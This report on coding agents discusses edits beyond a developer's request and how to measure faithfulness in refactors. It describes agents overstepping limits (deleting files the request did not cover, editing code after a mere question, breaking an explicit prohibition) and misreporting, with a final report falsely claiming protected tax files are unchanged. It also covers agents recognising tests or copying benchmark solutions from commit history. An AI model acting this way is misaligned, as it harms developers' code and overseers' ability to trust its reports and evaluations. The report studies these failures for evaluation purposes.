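Average overreach was low in all three situations, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten audits got the lowest score. One model kept breaking an explicit prohibition that the other two obeyed.

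Some of the edits agents make after a question are understandable, since a developer who asks why a page is slow may want it made faster. But editing is harmful when the developer only wants to understand the code, which is a common reason for a prompt in SWE-chat. Before the billing split, for example, a developer might ask, "Why does the export write 12.50 and not 12.5?" An agent that treats this as a complaint will remove the zero, and the finance department's import may fail.

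### Matching failures to causes

An experiment points to a cause when changing one thing changes the behaviour. By that standard the evidence is uneven:

| What the agent did | Likeliest cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote new code to match an outdated file | Ranking | Fairly good: one sentence about priority reversed it |
| Rewrote working modules to match the file | Ranking and a wrong guess about scope | Moderate: the sentence stopped it, but only one agent did it |
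| Deleted files that the request didn't cover | A wrong guess about scope | Good: stating the scope removed nearly all of it |
| Edited code after a question | A wrong guess about scope | Suggestive: nobody compared it with a clear "don't change anything" |
| Kept refactoring clean code | Excess compliance | Moderate: it continued under several kinds of prompt |

Both the file's wording and the agent's interpretation of it are needed to explain the rewritten modules, because both agents received the file as an instruction and only Codex CLI changed existing code. A rule such as "use `print` for status messages" doesn't specify whether it applies to old modules. Claude Code applied it only to new code, while Codex CLI sometimes applied it to the whole project.

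These causes could also be hard to tell apart. An agent that edits code after being asked a question may be guessing at the user's wishes or may be too eager to be useful to the user, and Lim and Neo's design doesn't distinguish between the two. None of the three causes explains why a model would break a clear prohibition that nothing outranks. Persistence in finishing the task is a possible cause, which OpenAI also suspects in its own models.

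The remedies also differ. A stronger preservation instruction should help an agent that misjudges the scope. It may do little if a higher-ranking rule requires the change, and in that case the developer would have to remove that rule. For repeated refactoring, a stopping condition such as "if nothing is clearly wrong, leave the code as it is" would probably help, but none of these studies tested that instruction.

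### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent is an unreliable way to find the cause, as the experiment with outdated files shows. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and Codex CLI in 2, yet both agents followed the file in the great majority of their choices. With the added sentence requesting such reports, both reported conflicts in every run. Whether an agent mentions a conflict depends a good deal on the model and the prompt, and is weak evidence of what decided the edit.

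Claude Code also correctly reported that the code and the file disagreed, which is useful to a developer who wants to correct the file. But describing the conflict doesn't explain why the agent resolved it in one direction.

An agent's explanation after the event, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is even weaker evidence of the cause. If the session shows an instruction and then a violation, "I ignored your instruction" is the obvious thing for the agent to write, even if the real cause was a competing rule in AGENTS.md.

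A developer who suspects a line in CLAUDE.md can get better evidence by restoring the original files, deleting that line and repeating the request. A single repeat can mislead, because agents don't make the same choices every time. Codex CLI rewrote existing code in a quarter of its runs, so a second run could easily leave the code intact by chance, whether or not the deleted line was the problem.

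Asking an agent a question can cause further damage. In the Cursor forum report, a question led an agent to delete an input, so it is safer to block edits before asking.

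## How to measure faithfulness to a requested change

Most coding benchmarks report only a resolve rate, which is too crude to measure faithfulness in a refactor. An agent can pass every test and still break an untested CSV export, or fail because a test expects a function name that nobody mentioned.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human reviewers' decisions. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

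The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for this strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that had passed the tests. Some rejected patches were badly written or did not fix the problem, and others broke unrelated code that no test covered.

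The gap may be smaller today, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents could not respond to a review. But the human versions of these patches changed only about 17 lines on average, and a large refactor gives a reviewer far more to object to.

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

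OpenAI audited only the tasks that were hardest for models, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and the tasks it didn't audit may also have flaws.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch could pass.

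### Five scores for one refactor

A fairer test scores five things separately. Suppose the billing developer also tells the agent not to edit five files of tax rules that another team owns. The agent has to connect all 20 of the old module's call sites, the places elsewhere in the codebase that call its functions, to the new packages. When it finishes, all the existing tests pass.

| Measure | Result | Score |
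|---|---|---|
| Completion of the requested change | 18 of 20 call sites moved | 90% |
| Preserved behaviour | 37 of 40 behaviours kept | 92.5% |
| Untouched protected code | 1 of 5 protected files changed | 80% |
| Necessity of the edits | 24 of 30 code units needed | 80% |
| Accuracy of the final report | 4 of 5 claims true | 80% |

The false claim is that the tax files are unchanged.

The average is 84.5%. If a second agent left all five tax files alone and moved only 13 call sites, but otherwise got the same results, its average would be 83.5%. The agent that broke a direct prohibition would therefore score higher. Most developers would probably prefer the second patch, because a search will find the seven missing call sites, while a changed tax rule could put wrong amounts on invoices for months.

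The 80% for protected files also depends on how many files the developer listed. With 50 files off limits, one changed file would give a score of 98%, although the damage would be the same. Evaluators should therefore report whether the agent kept or broke a prohibition, and give the size of any violation separately. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of project rules, labels each rule "must" or "should". Evaluators could use the same labels here, failing the whole run if the agent breaks a "must" and only lowering its score if it breaks a "should".

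### Completion

An evaluator can list the call sites with a code-analysis tool before the refactor and check each one afterwards. This can overstate faithfulness, because a call site may point to a new package where the function is empty, or the agent may have copied a function and left the old version in place. The evaluator should therefore also confirm that each function has a working body and exists in only one place.

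Allowing for several valid solutions is harder. One agent may call a package `invoices` and another `invoicing`, and tests taken from a developer's own refactor would reject one of them. The evaluator can put the required names in the request, or check only for properties that any good split would have, such as no remaining imports of the old module. Checking properties is fairer to unusual solutions, but it may also accept poor ones that a human reviewer can catch, such as three packages that all depend on each other.

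### Preserved behaviour

The simplest method is characterization testing, which compares the new version's outputs with those recorded from the old version. For a billing module, for example, the recordings should include the error messages and the audit log as well as the CSV export. The comparison has to ignore timestamps and random identifiers, which will differ even if nothing is wrong.

Recorded outputs cover only the inputs that somebody chose. Differential fuzzing adds many generated inputs, but it doesn't aim them at the code that changed. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, built a tool that does:

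1. The tool gives a language model the patch. If outside code can't call a changed function directly, the tool also finds a public function that leads to it.
2. The model writes tests, and the tool runs them on the old and new versions.
3. If some changed lines never ran, the tool marks them, adds the test that came closest and has the model write more tests.
4. The tool runs each test again and discards any whose result has changed, since those results are unreliable.

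Two versions behave differently if their outputs differ, if only one fails, or if they fail with different types of error. The tool found a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. Each pull request took about 16 minutes to check and cost about four cents.

This definition would need changes for the billing refactor. "Invoice 1042 not found" and "No such invoice: 1042" can have the same error type, so the tool could miss the reworded message. It could also flag a correct move, because a test that imports a function from its old location fails only on the new version. The evaluator would have to give the tool a list of old and new locations, or test only through interfaces that aren't supposed to move. Hu and colleagues also excluded pull requests that changed more than three source files, so their results don't show how well the method works on a large refactor.

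Most pull requests are meant to change behaviour. To separate intended changes from accidental ones, Hu and colleagues took 70 pull requests where only their tool had found a difference. They had a model compare a sample of the differences with the developer's description. The model flagged seven as possible accidents, and five were real bugs. The researchers inspected only those seven, so the number of bugs the model missed is unknown.

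A refactor has few intended changes in behavior, so the developer can list them in advance, such as "refunds now round to the nearest cent". Any other difference counts against the agent. This works only if the list is complete, so evaluators should review unexpected differences before calling them losses.

### Checking the checks with planted bugs

If the checks find no difference, either the refactor preserved the behaviour or the checks were too weak to detect the change. To help tell which, the evaluator makes copies of the old module, puts one bug in each copy and counts how many the checks catch. The bugs should resemble the damage that agents do, such as a missing trailing zero, a reworded error message or a refund missing from the audit log.

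The catch rate also gives a rough correction:

estimated losses = losses found ÷ share of planted bugs caught

If the checks catch 30 of 40 planted bugs, or 75%, the three lost behaviours found in the billing example suggest about four real losses (3 ÷ 0.75). This assumes that planted bugs are as easy to catch as real ones. The evaluator should remove any planted changes that don't affect the program's behaviour before calculating the rate, because no test can catch them.

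### Static checks

Static checks compare two versions of the code without running either. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) applied several to 450 Java files that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had each refactored. Public methods remained intact in 94.2% of Claude's files, 93.3% of GPT-5.5's and 86.2% of Gemini's. Other checks covered error handling, conditions and assertions, which are statements that stop a program when an assumption is false.

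All three models passed the assertion check on exactly 257 of the 450 files, although they edited in quite different ways. When given a plain refactoring prompt for 150 of the files, the same models had a pass rate of 100%. The check may have been measuring something about the files or the workflow rather than what the models did. Evaluators can look for such false alarms by running each check on an unchanged file and on a refactor known to be correct.

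Checks with thresholds can also miss losses. One of the tool's checks requires only 85% of the original methods to remain, so a module with 40 methods could lose six and still pass. Waseem and colleagues caution that none of the checks proves that behaviour is unchanged. Static checks are most useful for quickly finding missing pieces in code that is hard to run.

### Protected files and necessary edits

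Protected files are the easiest of the five to measure, because a program can compare each file before and after. But the final patch won't show an edit that the agent made and then undid, so the evaluator also needs the session log. The behaviour checks have to catch cases where the agent changes what a protected file does without editing it, by altering a function that the file calls.

Sometimes a refactor can't be completed without breaking a prohibition. If one of the tax files imports the old billing module, no agent can finish the split without either changing that file or leaving part of the old module in place. For *ANCHOR*, a benchmark of developers' constraints, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) had five engineers review the constraints from 50 tasks. The engineers judged 94% of the constraints feasible. With about eight constraints per task, roughly 39% of tasks would contain at least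 one infeasible constraint if these were spread at random (1 − 0.94⁸). It is worth having a developer complete the refactor within the rules before any agent attempts it.

An evaluator can measure necessity by undoing one unit of the patch at a time, as is done with patches to whole repositories. A unit counts as needed if undoing it makes any completion or preservation check fail. Six units in the billing patch appear unneeded, but a developer should read them before counting them against the agent, because they may be needed for something no check covers.

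### The final report

The evaluator can split the agent's final message into claims and check each one against the files and the session log. For example, if the agent claims "All tests pass", the log should contain a test command run after the last edit, with a passing result.

A vague message such as "The refactor is complete" can score well on this measure because it contains only one claim to check. The evaluator should also list what the developer needs to know and count how many of those items the message includes. In the billing example, the list would include the changed tax file and the two call sites that still use the old module.

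Reporting was the weakest of ten categories in ANCHOR. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and harness, agents met 41.0% of the constraints on reporting, compared with 66.6% of those that limited which code they could change. The 41.0% may be too high, because the model that judged the runs sometimes accepted a report that contained only some of the required items, and sometimes passed an agent that had acknowledged a constraint without acting on it.

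### Benchmarks of standing instructions

Several benchmarks already score whether agents follow rules while they work in a repository. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws its rules from system prompts, instruction files, tool descriptions and user requests. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a series of about seven requests. Project rules apply throughout the series, and further rules are added or replaced along the way. The table shows the range of model results on each benchmark.

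| Benchmark | Individual rules followed | All rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| *OctoBench*, Ding and colleagues | 79.8% to 85.6% | 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks |
| *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen and colleagues | 60.6% to 80.4% | 1.1% to 12.7% of requests |
| *ANCHOR*, Zhu and colleagues | 32.4% to 70.1% | 1.0% to 19.0% of tasks |

The gap between the columns is partly due to OctoBench having about 33 checks per task, which gives a model many chances to fail. Large refactors are risky for the same reason. If failures were independent, a model that passed 85.6% of checks would complete only about 1% of tasks without a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 28.1% without one, so its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks.

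The second column has its own weakness, since it treats a missing line in a report the same as a deleted feature, but it is still useful alongside the completion rate. In ANCHOR, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness completed 43.6% of the tasks but followed every rule in only 19.0%. So in at least 24.6% of the tasks, it produced working code but failed at least one check.

Wen and colleagues also found that compliance fell as sessions went on. The best model, GLM-5.2, followed every rule in 27.6% of the first two requests but in only 2.6% of the ninth and tenth. The drop may overstate the effect of session length, because only the longer tasks have a ninth request, and those tasks may be harder from the start. Compliance declined less over time for rules in the project's instruction file than for rules in the user's messages. Agents also followed new rules more reliably than replacements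 for old ones.

None of the three tests large refactors. The agents in MTAC-IFBench mostly build new programs, and in more than half of the ANCHOR tasks the developers' own patch changes at most two files. A design from *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) might suit a staged refactor. The agent works in one continuous session, and tests for earlier requirements run again after each request, which shows when something first broke. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) used scripts to check agents' commits in real projects against the projects' instruction files. Compliance was common but varied with the kind of instruction and the agent.

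### A controlled experiment

To find out what a preservation instruction does, researchers could give the same agent the same refactor with three versions of the request:

| Version | Added to the request |
|---|---|
| No instruction | Nothing |
| General | "Keep all existing behaviour unchanged." |
| Specific | "Keep every public function, the CSV export and all error messages unchanged. Don't edit the five tax files." |

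The version with no instruction is necessary because an agent may leave the tax files alone anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) withheld rules from some runs to find out what models do by default. Twelve models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against their defaults, so some apparent obedience is what the models would have done without the rule.

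The specific version also identifies which behaviours matter. A fourth version could give the agent the same facts without an instruction, such as "The finance department imports the CSV export." If that worked equally well, the agent had mainly been missing information rather than a command.

Each version should run in a short session, a long session that fits in the context window, and a session long enough to trigger compaction. The opening message could list the same smaller jobs to finish before the split and add more for the longer sessions. The researchers should record whether the instruction was still in the prompt when the agent edited the protected code. If the specific version helps in short sessions but not after compaction, and the summary has dropped the instruction, forgetting is the likely cause. If the instruction is still there, the researchers have to look for another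 cause.

Every version also needs the same checks. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) uses identical task descriptions and functional tests in all three of its conditions, and scores compliance with project practices separately from whether the code works. In the billing experiment, all five measures matter in every condition, because an instruction that prevents lost behaviour by making the agent stop early doesn't help much.

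Measuring an instruction's effect takes many runs. Suppose agents edit a protected file in 20% of runs without an instruction and 5% with one. Researchers would need about 75 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing three versions at three session lengths would take 675 runs for one model in one harness. They should also use many different refactors, since they can learn little about other code from 75 attempts at one billing module. Repeated attempts at the same refactor tend to resemble each other, which raises the required number of runs further.

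Several developers should do some of the same refactors under the same instructions, as a baseline for the agent. METR's reviewers approved 68% of human patches. Without that figure, a reader would blame the models for every rejection, including those caused by strict or inconsistent reviewers. If experienced developers also preserve only 37 of the 40 billing behaviours, the agent's score is a sign of a difficult task or a poor specification.

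### Unreliable judges

A script can check whether a file changed, but a person or a model has to judge whether a report is misleading. In a sample from ANCHOR, the model's judgments matched the majority verdict of five engineers 89.4% of the time. Agreement was lowest on rules about the order of steps and about which of two rules takes priority.

Even a small judge error rate matters when a task has to pass every check. With about ten checks per task, as in ANCHOR, a judge that wrongly failed 5% of the rules an agent had followed would pass a perfect run only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A lenient judge would instead pass some rules the agent broke.

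Using several judges shows how much the score depends on the choice of judge. In OctoBench, the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed every rule ranged from 25.9% to 31.3% across three judge models. For a refactor, people should check every pass or fail verdict on a protected item and a random sample of the other verdicts.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI published an excerpt of GPT-5.2's reasoning from a SWE-bench Verified task, in which the model recalled the project's later release notes and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." An agent that expects hidden tests may take more care than usual, or focus on what the tests are likely to cover.

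A related problem with familiar code is that a model may have memorized the solution. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions. The test environment may also contain the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

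Researchers can reduce both problems by using private code, deleting any history that contains the answer and writing the request the way a developer would. They can also search the agent's reasoning for mentions of being tested, although a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Comparing test results with ordinary work is a better safeguard. If an agent edits protected files in 2% of test runs but in 10% of a team's real sessions, the test is missing something about how the team uses the agent.
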